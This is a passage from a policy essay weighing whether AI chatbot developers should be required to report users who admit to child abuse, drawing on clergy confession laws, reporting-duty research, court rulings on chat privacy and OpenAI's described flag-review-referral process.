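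Other people kept their exemptions. Supervisors in businesses and charities who were not listed as mandatory reporters could still withhold what they learned through a privileged communication. Cascade PBS's *Judge sides with Catholic bishops in WA mandatory reporting suit* (2025) reported that state law also exempted university lawyers and their staff when the information related to representing a client.

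Eleven Catholic clergy, led by the Archbishop of Seattle, sued in May 2025. They told the court that they would not break the seal of confession whatever the penalty. Their dioceses already required priests to report suspected abuse unless they had learned of it only in confession, so for Catholics the dispute was about that exception.

American courts usually allow a law to restrict religious practice incidentally if it is neutral and applies to everyone. A law that treats religious conduct worse than comparable secular conduct must pass strict scrutiny, a much harder test that requires the state to have an interest of the highest importance and to pursue it in the way that least restricts religion. Judge David Estudillo concluded on 18 July that the Washington law would probably fail this test. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Etienne v. Ferguson*, he found that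 the law burdened the priests' faith and changed the existing rules solely for clergy. He also found a less restrictive alternative, since 25 other states require clergy to report abuse but exempt what clergy learn only in confession.

Protecting children is an interest of the highest importance, but the judge asked why it required denying clergy an exemption that the state gave to other professionals. He called the state's failure to explain this "likely fatal" to the law.

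The state could reasonably reply that nurses, psychologists and counsellors were already mandatory reporters and had no exemption for privileged communications either. The result therefore depended heavily on whether the judge compared clergy to psychologists, in which case the law ended a special favour, or to lawyers, in which case it singled clergy out.

On 14 October 2025, at the request of both sides, the court entered a final judgment that permanently bars state and county prosecutors from enforcing the law against Catholic confession or any other privileged communication with clergy. The state agreed not to appeal. No higher court has reviewed the reasoning, so it does not bind judges elsewhere. Most of the duty survived, because clergy still became mandatory reporters for what they learn outside confession, as Cornfield (2025) noted in *Judge blocks WA requirement for priests to report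 child abuse*.

A legislature could avoid the objection by treating all confidences alike. Ireland's 2012 Act does this by preserving every privilege. The Ombudsman's proposal would have done it by overriding the privileges of lawyers, mediators and counsellors as well as priests. Queensland's law falls between the two because, although it binds every adult, it removes the protection for confession but not for lawyers.

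### What unequal treatment would mean for digital services

If a state required only AI chat companies to report users who admit to abusing a child, the duty to report would depend on which digital service the user chose. A man could type the same admission into a chatbot, a search engine or an online diary. All three companies might store his words in readable form, but only the chatbot company would have to report him.

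The chatbot company would have a weaker legal case than the priests did. It could not reuse the argument that won in Washington, because it has no religious practice to defend and a conversation with its product cannot be a sacramental confession, which requires a priest. American courts generally let legislatures regulate one kind of business and not another if there is any rational basis for the distinction. The company might have a stronger case if it argued that the law burdens speech.

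The objection still matters for policy, because a legislature that exempts a service should be able to give a good reason.

| Service left out of the duty | Reason for leaving it out | Weakness of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | Queries are short and hard to interpret | Many search engines now hold conversations too |
| Email and online documents | The service stores words and does not respond to them | The stored admission may be just as clear |
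| Online therapy with a human | The therapist may already have a reporting duty | The platform may hold messages the therapist has not read |
| Chatbots the company cannot read | The company has nothing to report | Dangerous users can switch to them |
| Models that run on the user's own computer | No company holds the conversation | Dangerous users can switch to them |

The last two exemptions are the easiest to justify, because a company cannot report information it does not have. They may also do the most to undermine the duty, since a user who is planning a crime has more reason than most to look for a private service. Leaving out email and online documents is harder to justify for past crimes than for planned ones. A legislature has a reason to treat chatbots differently when a crime is being planned, because a chatbot can help someone plan an attack, but a written admission of past abuse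 is the same evidence wherever it was typed.

Equal treatment can also be an argument for requiring AI companies to report. A psychologist in Washington who hears that a patient is abusing a child must report it, while a company whose chatbot receives the same information generally need not, even if an employee reads the conversation. Anyone who supports the psychologist's duty needs a reason to exempt the company. The reason might be that the psychologist knows the patient and can judge whether the story is true.

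A duty based on knowledge would avoid most of these problems. It could cover any company, whether its product is a chatbot, an online diary or something else, once an employee has read a credible admission. But like Queensland's offence, it would give companies a reason to review fewer conversations.

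## Whether mandatory reporting brings abuse to light

A reporting duty is worth having only if it helps the authorities find and protect victims. The best evidence that such a duty can help comes from Western Australia, where confirmed cases of child sexual abuse doubled after the state required teachers, doctors, nurses and police to report it. The evidence is much weaker for extending the duty to every adult, as Queensland did, and there is almost no evidence on extending it to confession.

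### Western Australia before and after 2009

Western Australia first required certain professionals to report child sexual abuse to the state's child protection agency on 1 January 2009. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification* (Mathews, Lee and Norman, 2016) counts the reports these professionals made in the three years before the law and the four years after it. It also counts how many of those reports the agency investigated, and how many it substantiated, meaning that it found enough evidence to confirm abuse.

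| Annual average | 2006–2008 | 2009–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by these professionals | 662 | 2,448 |
| Reports investigated | 451 | 1,363 |
| Reports confirmed | 160 | 327 |

The extra reports led to confirmed cases less often than the earlier ones. Before the law, about one report in four led to a confirmed case. Afterwards there were 1,786 more reports a year and 167 more confirmed cases, or about one for every eleven additional reports. That is unsurprising, since professionals were probably reporting the clearest cases already. Confirming the extra 167 cases took about 900 more investigations a year, which seems justified for a crime this serious and this well hidden.

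The share of reports that the agency investigated fell significantly in the first two years, then returned to its earlier level. Mandate Now (2016), a British group that campaigns for reporting duties, noted that confirmed cases then rose to about 380 a year. Reports from teachers increased the most, overtaking those from the police.

The study's main weakness is that other things besides the law may have changed in 2009. The state of Victoria is a useful comparison because its reporting duty had hardly changed since 1993. *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse* (2020) tracked reports from everyone in both states, including relatives and neighbours. In Western Australia, the number of children in sexual abuse reports rose from about 310 per 100,000 before the law to about 540 in 2009 and 2010. Victoria's rate stayed near 335 until the end of 2009, so the law is the most likely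 cause of Western Australia's initial jump. But Victoria's rate climbed to 580 by 2012 with no change in its law, so something other than the duty could also explain part of Western Australia's later increase.

A longer study of Victoria, *Reports of child sexual abuse of boys and girls* (Mathews, Bromfield and colleagues, 2017), supports the same conclusion. It covers reports made in the state from 1993 to 2012. Reports that ended in a confirmed case, a finding of harm or a referral to services increased nearly fivefold for girls and twelvefold for boys. Most of the increase came after 2008, when the duty to report had already been in force for 15 years. By then, government inquiries had made people more aware of abuse, and the agency had received more money.

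*Mandatory Reporting Laws and Identification of Child Abuse and Neglect* (Mathews, 2014) compares Victoria with Ireland before either of the Irish reporting Acts, when Ireland had no duty to report. The two had almost the same number of children, but Victoria received twice as many reports of sexual abuse (5,870 against 2,962) and confirmed nearly five times as many (989 against 209).

The duty cannot directly explain all of that gap. People in Victoria who had no duty to report, such as relatives and neighbours, reported 453 of the confirmed cases, more than twice Ireland's total. The duty on professionals may have made everyone more alert, but the Irish authorities may also have investigated less or demanded more proof. A comparison of two places cannot separate these explanations.

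### Duties on every adult and on clergy

Some US states require every adult to report child abuse, as Queensland does for sexual offences, while others require it only of certain professions. *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups of states using 2013 records of 204,414 children. States with universal duties did not have higher rates of reports or of confirmed cases. Investigators in those states were less likely to confirm any given report, and the difference was almost twice as large for reports from non-professionals as for reports from professionals. The data cover only physical abuse in a single year, so they cannot show how changing a state's law affects reports of sexual abuse.

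Other American studies reached different results. Palusci, Vandervort and Lewis (2016), in *Does changing mandated reporting laws improve child maltreatment reporting*, examined large counties in 2000 and 2010 and found higher report rates for physical and sexual abuse under universal duties. Child Trends' *Mandated Reporting Policies Do Not Promote More Accurate Reporting of Suspected Neglect* (2024) used reports from the 2019 fiscal year that agencies had accepted for a response, and found no overall link between universal duties and the chance that investigators would confirm a report. That chance measures the accuracy of reports and is a poor guide to how many abused children a duty helps to find. If a law doubled the number of reports and their quality stayed the same, investigators would find twice as many abused children, but the chance of confirming each report would not change.

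Reviewers at an AI company are somewhat like the non-professionals in these studies, because they have never met the child. They may have a much more detailed account than a neighbour would, but they cannot watch the child's behaviour over a school term as a teacher can. The good results from Western Australia come from people who could observe children in this way. Many of their reports presumably began with something a child said or did, whereas a priest or a chatbot may have only the abuser's account.

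Even trained professionals differ in how much suspicion they need before they report. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, compared paediatricians in the United States, who must report, with those in Germany, who have no such duty. They concluded that doctors' inconsistent thresholds influenced reporting more than the law did, although a survey can capture only what doctors say their thresholds are.

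There is less research on clergy. *Effects of Clergy Reporting Laws on Child Maltreatment Report Rates* (Vandervort and Palusci, 2014) analysed about 754,000 reports from 213 large counties in 18 states in 2000. After adjusting for poverty, crime and other local conditions, it found no significant difference in total reports where the law named clergy as reporters. Confirmed cases were lower there by about 8 per 1,000 children.

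Clergy reporting duties probably did not cause that difference, because clergy make few reports even where the law requires them to. A more likely explanation is that states define and confirm abuse differently. In 2000, Florida confirmed 15.5 reports per 1,000 children, while Pennsylvania confirmed 1.7. Vandervort and Palusci warned that their comparison could not establish causes. They also counted states as having a clergy duty even if the law exempted confession, so their results provide almost no evidence about laws like Queensland's.

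The 2016 study by Palusci and colleagues is more informative because some states had changed their laws between 2000 and 2010. Total reports grew faster in those states, but there were fewer confirmed cases of physical abuse, sexual abuse and neglect. In the 2010 data alone, however, clergy reporting duties were associated with more confirmed sexual abuse. It is hard to tell from this whether requiring clergy to report helps.

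### From a report to a protected child

Most reports do not end in a confirmed case. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the latest US federal figures, reported 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024. Agencies accepted 47 per cent of them for an investigation or an alternative response, and identified 532,228 children as victims. A referral can concern several children, so dividing victims by referrals would be misleading. For a fairer comparison, HHS, the US health department, reported that about 3.1 million children received a response in 2023 and that agencies identified 546,159 of them, or about 18 per cent, as victims.

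Australian agencies investigate a smaller share. In 2024–25, people reported concerns about 274,944 children in Australia, excluding Queensland, according to the Productivity Commission's *Report on Government Services 2026* (2026). Agencies completed investigations for 80,897 children (29 per cent of the number reported) and confirmed maltreatment, or a risk of it, for 37,854 (14 per cent of the number reported and nearly half of the number investigated). Official totals like these are only a rough guide to sexual abuse, which accounted for 7.7 per cent of maltreatment in the US figures for 2024, according to the Child Welfare League of America's *The Nation's Children* (2026). Most of the rest was neglect.

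An unconfirmed report may still be true. Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old has started to act out sexual scenes, and the child says nothing to the investigator. Sexual abuse happens in private and usually leaves no physical evidence, so the investigator may have to close the case even if the teacher was right. Child Trends acknowledges that an unsubstantiated finding can mean either that no maltreatment occurred or that there was too little evidence to prove it. Research that Vandervort and Palusci cite found that children in confirmed and unconfirmed cases face similar risks.

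Agencies also help many children without confirming abuse. In 2024, US agencies provided services to 296,738 victims and 583,698 other children, according to the Child Welfare League of America. Some of the others were probably victims' siblings, but judging by these numbers, many unconfirmed reports seem to have led agencies to families who needed help. Other reports are wrong and put innocent families through an investigation. The official figures don't show how many reports are of each kind.

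A rise in reports is weak evidence that more children are safe. A second report about a child whom the agency already knows adds to the total without finding anyone new. Even confirming abuse protects a child only if someone then stops it, and the Western Australian study had no data on what help the children received.

Reports and confirmed cases can also move in opposite directions. In Australia, the number of children reported rose from 49 to 53 per 1,000 between 2019–20 and 2023–24, while the number with confirmed maltreatment fell from 8.7 to 7.3, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *The process of determining child maltreatment*. *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024* (Finkelhor and Saito, 2026) describes a similar divergence in the United States. Abuse may have declined, the additional reports may have been weaker, or agencies may have applied stricter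 standards. In Victoria, however, both rose in 2024–25, reports by 8.6 per cent and confirmed cases by 13.2 per cent, according to the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing's *Child protection additional service delivery data 2024–25*.

### Victims and families who avoid help

Some people stay away from doctors and counsellors because they fear a report. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, a review of research on migrant families in Australia, describes pregnant adolescents who said that health workers' reporting duties made it harder for them to seek prenatal care. They had also avoided medical attention after violence at home. But other children in the review reported the abuse themselves and asked to leave their parents' care.

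India requires every adult to report child sexual offences, much as Queensland does. Research cited in *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a 2026 review of confidentiality in psychotherapy, found that adolescents in India hide their need for counselling or sexual health services because they expect a report to the police. Mandatory reporting can also take the decision to report away from the victim. *It Would’ve Been So Beautiful*, a paper on adolescents who had experienced sexual assault, notes that American reporting duties apply whether or not the young person wants a report.

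These studies establish that some people avoid help but not how many, since nobody records those who never seek it. Many victims would have said nothing anyway. According to a review cited in *Comparing Reports of Child Sexual and Physical Abuse*, 60 to 70 per cent of adult survivors had not disclosed the abuse during childhood. In Western Australia, confirmed cases doubled despite any silence the duty caused.

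Abusers have much stronger reasons than victims to fear a report. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Reporting and investigation* records the objection that reporting duties may make abusers less likely to seek help. The Western Australian figures don't show whether this happens, because they don't include abusers who avoid treatment.

### Therapists' warnings and the homicide rate

The most alarming evidence about silence concerns US state laws on the therapist's duty to protect. In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, Edwards (2011) classified these laws state by state and compared each state's homicide rates before and after it adopted one, using data from 1981 to 2003. After adjusting for national trends and for local conditions such as unemployment, police spending and suicide rates, Edwards found that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by 5 per cent. The version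 published as Edwards (2014) reports the same figure.

Edwards attributes this to patients hiding violent thoughts or avoiding therapy, and to therapists turning away the patients most likely to make them liable. In one survey Edwards cites, 60 per cent of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But Edwards notes that therapists have a motive to exaggerate the harm, since the duty exposes them to lawsuits.

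The estimated effect is surprisingly large. Edwards cites British research suggesting that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10 per cent of homicides. If the American share were similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to increase the total by 5 per cent. The rise within this group could be smaller if the duty also kept many dangerous people out of treatment, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

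The timing of the laws is a further problem, because many states adopted them in the 1980s, shortly before or during the spread of crack cocaine, which drove up homicides much more in some places than in others. Edwards had no consistent measure of crack use and had to combine figures on drug deaths with later figures on cocaine arrests. The estimate also changed after a January 2010 draft, which put the increase at about 9 per cent, according to *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (Behar, 2010).

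However, Edwards found no comparable effect on other measures of crime, so the laws are less likely to have merely coincided with a general rise in crime. The study gives legislatures a reason to worry about silence, but I would not rely on its 5 per cent figure.

### What researchers know about confession

The fullest evidence on abusers who confess comes from Marie Keenan of University College Dublin, who interviewed seven priests and two religious brothers who had abused children. Eight of the nine had disclosed the abuse in confession. According to *Church must confront issue of Confession easing conscience of abusive clergy* in The Irish Times, only one could remember a confessor telling him that what he was doing was a crime. Confession played a part in these men's lives, although Alan Shatter had told Irish senators that it played no part in the cases that the major inquiries examined.

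One of the men said he had carefully chosen confessors who knew him personally and were bound to secrecy. Because they knew him, the anonymity of the confessional would not have stopped them from reporting him to the police. But like McArdle, he might not have confessed under a reporting law.

The Catholic bishops' objection assumes that it would be a loss if abusers stopped confessing, because a priest could no longer urge them to stop the abuse. Keenan's interviews with abusers suggest that confession often had the opposite effect, because it relieved their guilt. One man described using it "to clean the slate". Vincent Ryan, an Australian priest, also said that absolution had made him feel free for a moment, according to *Father Vincent Ryan confessed to abuse then continued to abuse children*. If abusers lose that relief when they stop confessing, a reporting law might do some good even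 if no priest ever makes a report.

One detail in the interviews supports the bishops. The man whose confessor rebuked him said this happened around "perhaps the second-last abuse", so he seems to have stopped soon afterwards. A single recollection cannot show that he stopped because of the rebuke. Keenan's sample is also tiny, the men had reasons to blame the Church, and abusers who stopped after their first confession would be unlikely to appear in it.

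There appear to be no published figures on how many disclosures Australian priests have reported since the confession laws took effect. Western Australia now includes ministers of religion among its mandatory reporters (Government of Western Australia, *Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in WA*). The state counted 5,186 mandatory reports in 2024–25, but this total combines all the professions (Government of Western Australia, *Child Protection Activity Performance Information 2024–2025*, 2025). A before-and-after study like the one on teachers would be very difficult, because nobody knows how many abusers confessed before the laws and priests will not say how many do so now.

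### Cover-ups, overload and silence

Supporters can argue that the laws' greatest benefit is to change how institutions behave. In many of the scandals that led to the laws, someone told a superior about the abuse, and the superior protected the institution. A legal duty lets a junior teacher go to the authorities without permission and makes it much riskier for a superior to order silence. The increase in teachers' reports in Western Australia fits this account, though it doesn't prove it. Statistics may also understate the benefit, because there is no record of the cover-ups that the laws prevent. A duty on AI developers could work the same way for a reviewer whose managers would prefer to ban a user without telling the authorities.

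Opponents can reply that overload and silence make each other worse, because a broad duty encourages reports from people who know little while the people with most to tell learn to keep quiet. Ho and colleagues warn that reports without enough evidence can divert resources from children in danger. Western Australia's agency recovered from its early difficulties, but the duty there covered only a few professions, and even at the peak their reports concerned only about one child in 210. People keeping quiet is also a bigger problem where a duty depends on abusers volunteering what they have done, as it does in the confessional and often would with a chatbot.

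## Whether a conversation with a chatbot is confidential

The case for a reporting duty assumes that a chat with an AI has no stronger claim to secrecy than a confession. Court rulings in 2025 and 2026 have left little doubt that this is true under current law. But someone could agree that chats deserve less secrecy than confessions and still deny that confession laws are a precedent for reporting chats, because a priest hears what the penitent chose to tell him, while a developer's employee reads what the user typed to a machine.

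### A chat compared with older confidences

People now bring to one chatbot what they might once have told a lawyer, typed into a search engine or written in a diary.

| | Who receives the words | What the speaker expects | What the recipient has promised | What the law protects | What good the secrecy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confession | A priest | Complete secrecy | Silence without exception | A privilege in some places, with carve-outs for child abuse in others | Repentance and religious freedom |
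| Therapy | A therapist | Secrecy, except in cases of danger | Confidentiality with stated exceptions | A privilege in most US courts, limited by reporting duties | Patients speak openly and get treatment |
| Legal advice | A lawyer | Secrecy | A professional duty of confidence | A strong privilege | People learn their rights and get a fair trial |
| Diary | Nobody | That nobody will read it | Nothing | No privilege, but police usually need a warrant | Freedom to think |
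| Search query | A search company | That no human will look | A privacy policy | No privilege, but some limits on disclosure | Freedom to look things up |
| Private message | A friend, through a company's servers | That only the friend will read it | Usually nothing from the friend, and a privacy policy from the company | No privilege, but limits on what the company may disclose | Open conversation |
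| Chatbot | A developer's servers, and sometimes its reviewers | Often that no human will read it | A privacy policy with wide exceptions | No general privilege, and disputed limits on disclosure | Any of the above, depending on the use |

A chat's legal protection is closest to that of a search query, though its content may be closer to that of a therapy session. Legal privilege usually depends on the relationship between the people talking, not the subject they discuss, and a chatbot has no fixed role. The same user may ask it for a recipe, ask about a divorce and admit to a crime, so a single confidentiality rule would suit some of these conversations badly.

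In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks chatbot conversations are best compared to private messages. He points out that usually only the user and the provider can see a prompt, so harmful content in a chat has no audience. He finds it hard to see why the same words should be less private in a chatbot than in a search, a text or an email.

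Geist is right that a company shouldn't browse chats any more than it should browse emails. But a private message also has a human recipient. If a man texts a friend that he is abusing a child, the friend can call the police, so the phone company doesn't need to. A chat with a chatbot feels more private because no person is listening, but that also means the developer may be the only one who can report what he says.

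### What the courts have decided

*Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Washington Post had found 12 legal cases that used people's chat histories. The best-known ruling came in February, when Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) considered in *United States v. Heppner* whether privilege protects a suspect's conversations with a public AI service. He believed the question was new nationwide.

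Prosecutors had accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and he later shared these reports with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege covered the documents.

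That privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff held that Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. He also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Heppner had agreed to a privacy policy under which Anthropic collected what he typed, used it for training and could disclose it to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". Rakoff thought that whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but he ruled against him on that too, partly because Claude says it does not give legal advice.

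Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* called the holding unremarkable, since the chats were no more privileged than a Google search. But Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude could have counted as a lawyer's agent, much like an outside expert, if the lawyer had told Heppner to use it.

Other courts have given chats more protection, but under the narrower work product doctrine, which lets people withhold material they prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff refused to apply it because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* describes several civil cases with the opposite result, mostly involving people who represented themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the court reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using them does not reveal anything to an opponent. In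 *Assini v. Hayward*, the court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a litigant's account materials. A Texas judge likewise protected most of a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations on 3 June 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

No appeals court had reviewed any of these decisions when Baker Donelson wrote about them. The decisions would be little help to a user who admits to abuse or plans an attack, because that user is not preparing a lawsuit.

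The largest disclosures have involved users with no connection to the dispute. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to keep ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. Lightcap (2025) explained on OpenAI's behalf, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, that the order covered chats users had deleted themselves. Deleted chats normally disappear from the company's systems within 30 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended the requirement for new chats as of 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep much of what it had already saved.

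The court also ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected, citing a case about secret wiretaps. Judge Sidney Stein rejected the comparison in January 2026 because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen, which quotes the ruling. The judge still considered users' privacy. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards that satisfied him: a sample drawn from tens of billions of chats, removal of personal details and strict limits on who could see the sample. OpenAI calls the demand an invasion of privacy in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, but it has complied.

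A court can also order the disclosure of a diary. In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, Judge Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. The victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which had fought to keep the logs secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge withheld only narrow portions, such as advice on making explosives and other weapons.

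Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT, though Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had argued that it does. The ruling will not settle the question, because it was about sealing court records and found only that OpenAI had not proved its point. But if other courts hold that the Act does not apply, developers will no longer face an important federal limit on giving users' chats to the police, and will not need an emergency to justify doing so.

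All of these rulings concern evidence that someone had asked a court for or obtained under a warrant, and none of them obliges a developer to volunteer information. Police with a warrant can read a suspect's diary, but that doesn't imply that shops that sell diaries should report what their customers write.

### What developers have promised

A priest promises absolute silence, whereas AI developers promise privacy with exceptions, which they set out in documents that many users never read. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) announced that a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others, and that the company may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It was not referring cases of self-harm, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore considered chats private enough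 to justify silence about a danger to the user, but not about a danger to someone else. Many therapists will also break a confidence to prevent a suicide.

In a privacy suit in August 2026, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms under which it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes another case, in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. Whether or not the allegations are true, consent to a privacy policy is weak evidence of what people expect when they tell a chatbot something painful.

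### Altman's proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants the law to protect chats much more. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he points to the legal privileges that cover what people tell doctors and lawyers. He argues that because people increasingly take the same questions to a chatbot, "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI" (quoted in Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*).

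The professions Altman chose as models already make exceptions for danger. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, observed that a therapist who knows someone will get hurt must warn them. In comments that the lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reproduces, he wondered whether the same should apply when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. His summary is slightly too general, since some US states permit therapists to give a warning but do not require it. Still, anyone who wants to extend the therapist's privilege to chatbots has to explain why its exceptions should not apply too. Altman's own plan includes some exceptions. Threats to someone's life or of harm on a societal scale could lead to human review, according to CADE's *OpenAI explains approach to privacy, freedom, and teen safety*.

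A legislature could adopt both a privilege and a reporting duty. An opponent in a divorce case could not obtain a user's chats, but the developer would still have to report a user who admitted to abusing a child. Psychologists in Washington State already work under such a combination.

Another difficulty with the proposal is that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", according to the legal scholar Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes in *Heppner*. A lawyer, for example, holds a licence, owes duties to the client and can lose the right to practise. A legislature could impose similar duties on developers, but developers would then have to accept a good deal of regulation in exchange for the privilege.

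The other difficulty is that a privilege might protect the developer more than the user. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Corley described ChatGPT's responses to the shooter as a central issue. The shooter is dead, and attorney-client privilege normally survives the client's death. Under a similar privilege for chats, the families might never have been able to use the logs to show what ChatGPT had told her. Such a privilege would need an exception for claims about the developer's own conduct.

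### Whether the developer is a confidant or an eavesdropper

Queensland's law can be used to support opposite conclusions about chatbots. One argument is that if even confession must give way to the safety of children, so must a chat, which has less protection. The opposing argument is that the confession laws bind a person to whom the penitent deliberately spoke, while a developer's employee is a third party who overhears, so the employee does not have the same duty to disclose.

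The argument from the strength of confession proves less than it seems to, because a conversation can have little confidentiality without anyone having a duty to report what was said. For example, conversations between bus passengers have almost no legal protection, yet the bus company has no duty to listen for admissions of crime.

Section 229BC is a problem for the overhearing objection because it applies to a neighbour who hears an admission through a wall as much as to a priest who hears it in the confessional.

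The developer is also unlike an ordinary eavesdropper, because it supplies the other half of the conversation. A phone company is an outsider to a call between two friends, whereas a chatbot user is typing to a product that the developer built and operates. None of the developer's employees takes part, however.

A legal duty on developers to search every chat would resemble a microphone in every confessional much more than it would resemble Queensland's present law on confession. Suppose the state ordered every parish to install a microphone, with software to detect talk of child abuse and an official to listen to whatever it flagged. Many supporters of the present law would object. Most penitents have abused nobody, and they would lose their privacy along with the few who had. The present law affects them far less, because it adds no new listener and requires nothing of a priest who hears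 only ordinary sins.

Now suppose that the parish had installed the microphone years ago for its own reasons and put up a notice about it. An employee checking the recordings hears a man confess that he abused his niece last week. Church law would require the employee to keep this secret, as it does anyone who learns of sins through a confession. But if the state requires the priest to report the abuse, it would be odd for it to excuse the employee because the man was talking to the priest. Someone who thinks the parish was wrong to record confessions could still think that the employee should call the police.

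Developers are closer to this second parish, because they already store chats and scan some of them for danger. So the overhearing objection, though a good argument against making companies start surveillance, is a poor argument against making a reviewer act on a credible admission. It still has some force, because a reporting duty could help to entrench the surveillance. Companies under pressure to stop scanning chats could cite the people their reports had saved.

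A customer leaves a diary in a rented storage locker. The storage company has a master key, but hardly anyone would want it to open the lockers and read what is inside. If a pipe burst and a worker drying the pages found a recent account of child abuse, most people would want the worker to report it. So far, the case supports a duty to report that depends on what a person actually knows.

But the company in this example only stores the diary, whereas a chatbot has to process every message to answer it, and the developer may use the messages to train its next model. A storage company whose machines read each diary and wrote replies in the margins could hardly claim to know as little about the contents as a landlord does. Still, a machine processing text is not the same as a person understanding it. The developer's involvement is a stronger reason to hold it responsible for its product's replies,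 for example when they help someone plan an attack, than to treat it as knowing every admission on its servers.

Suppose a man admits to a chatbot that he is abusing a child, and would never have done so had he known that human reviewers might read the chat. His mistake does not give him a good claim to the developer's silence. A penitent has a much firmer expectation of secrecy, which the Church has encouraged for centuries, yet Queensland's confession law overrode it. If the developer misled the man, he may have a complaint against it, but the child needs protection just as much.

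The mistaken belief that a conversation is confidential matters more for users who have done nothing wrong. A woman who describes violent fantasies about her former husband, but does not intend to act on them, may feel exposed and ashamed when she learns that a stranger has read them, even if the stranger decides not to report her. Therapists can reduce this problem by explaining the limits of confidentiality at the first session. A developer could show users a similar explanation, in a sentence or two, before their first conversation, but it would also warn the man who is abusing a child.

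## How AI developers find and report dangerous users today

AI developers already tell the police about some users who seem likely to hurt someone. When the danger is violence, developers largely decide for themselves which users to report. OpenAI made more than 200 such referrals between July and September 2026. In the best-known case, OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge.

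### From a flag to the police

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI describes a process with four stages.

1. Software scans users' messages and behaviour for signs of danger. Its tools include classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as threats, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.
2. When the software flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation that leads to a ban, or pass the case on.
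3. If the case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk against structured criteria. Only a limited number of cases get this far.
4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

Reviewers need the context because a single message can seem more or less dangerous than it is. Suppose a man writes on Wednesday that he will get revenge on his manager. The reviewer will probably dismiss the flag if the man asked on Monday for help with a thriller set in an office, but will probably pass the case on if he asked how to find out where someone lives.

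Anything the software misses never reaches a reviewer. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. The software that flags conversations for review could miss a dangerous one through the same kind of error.

OpenAI says its criteria are flexible enough that it can refer a case even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a date, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But the post does not list the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence is enough for a referral.

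OpenAI's wording has become firmer. In August 2025 it said it "may" refer imminent threats to the police, and by April 2026 it said it does notify them. This is still company policy, which OpenAI can change at any time.

A developer's position is most like a priest's at the second stage, because a person has now read the user's words. But an OpenAI reviewer who believes a user is planning an attack only starts an internal process, and colleagues then decide whether to tell the police.

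OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user, not the police. It closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal against a ban, but an appeal does little good once the police have the conversation. OpenAI's post does not say whether the company tells users that it has referred them to the police.

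### When the danger is to the user

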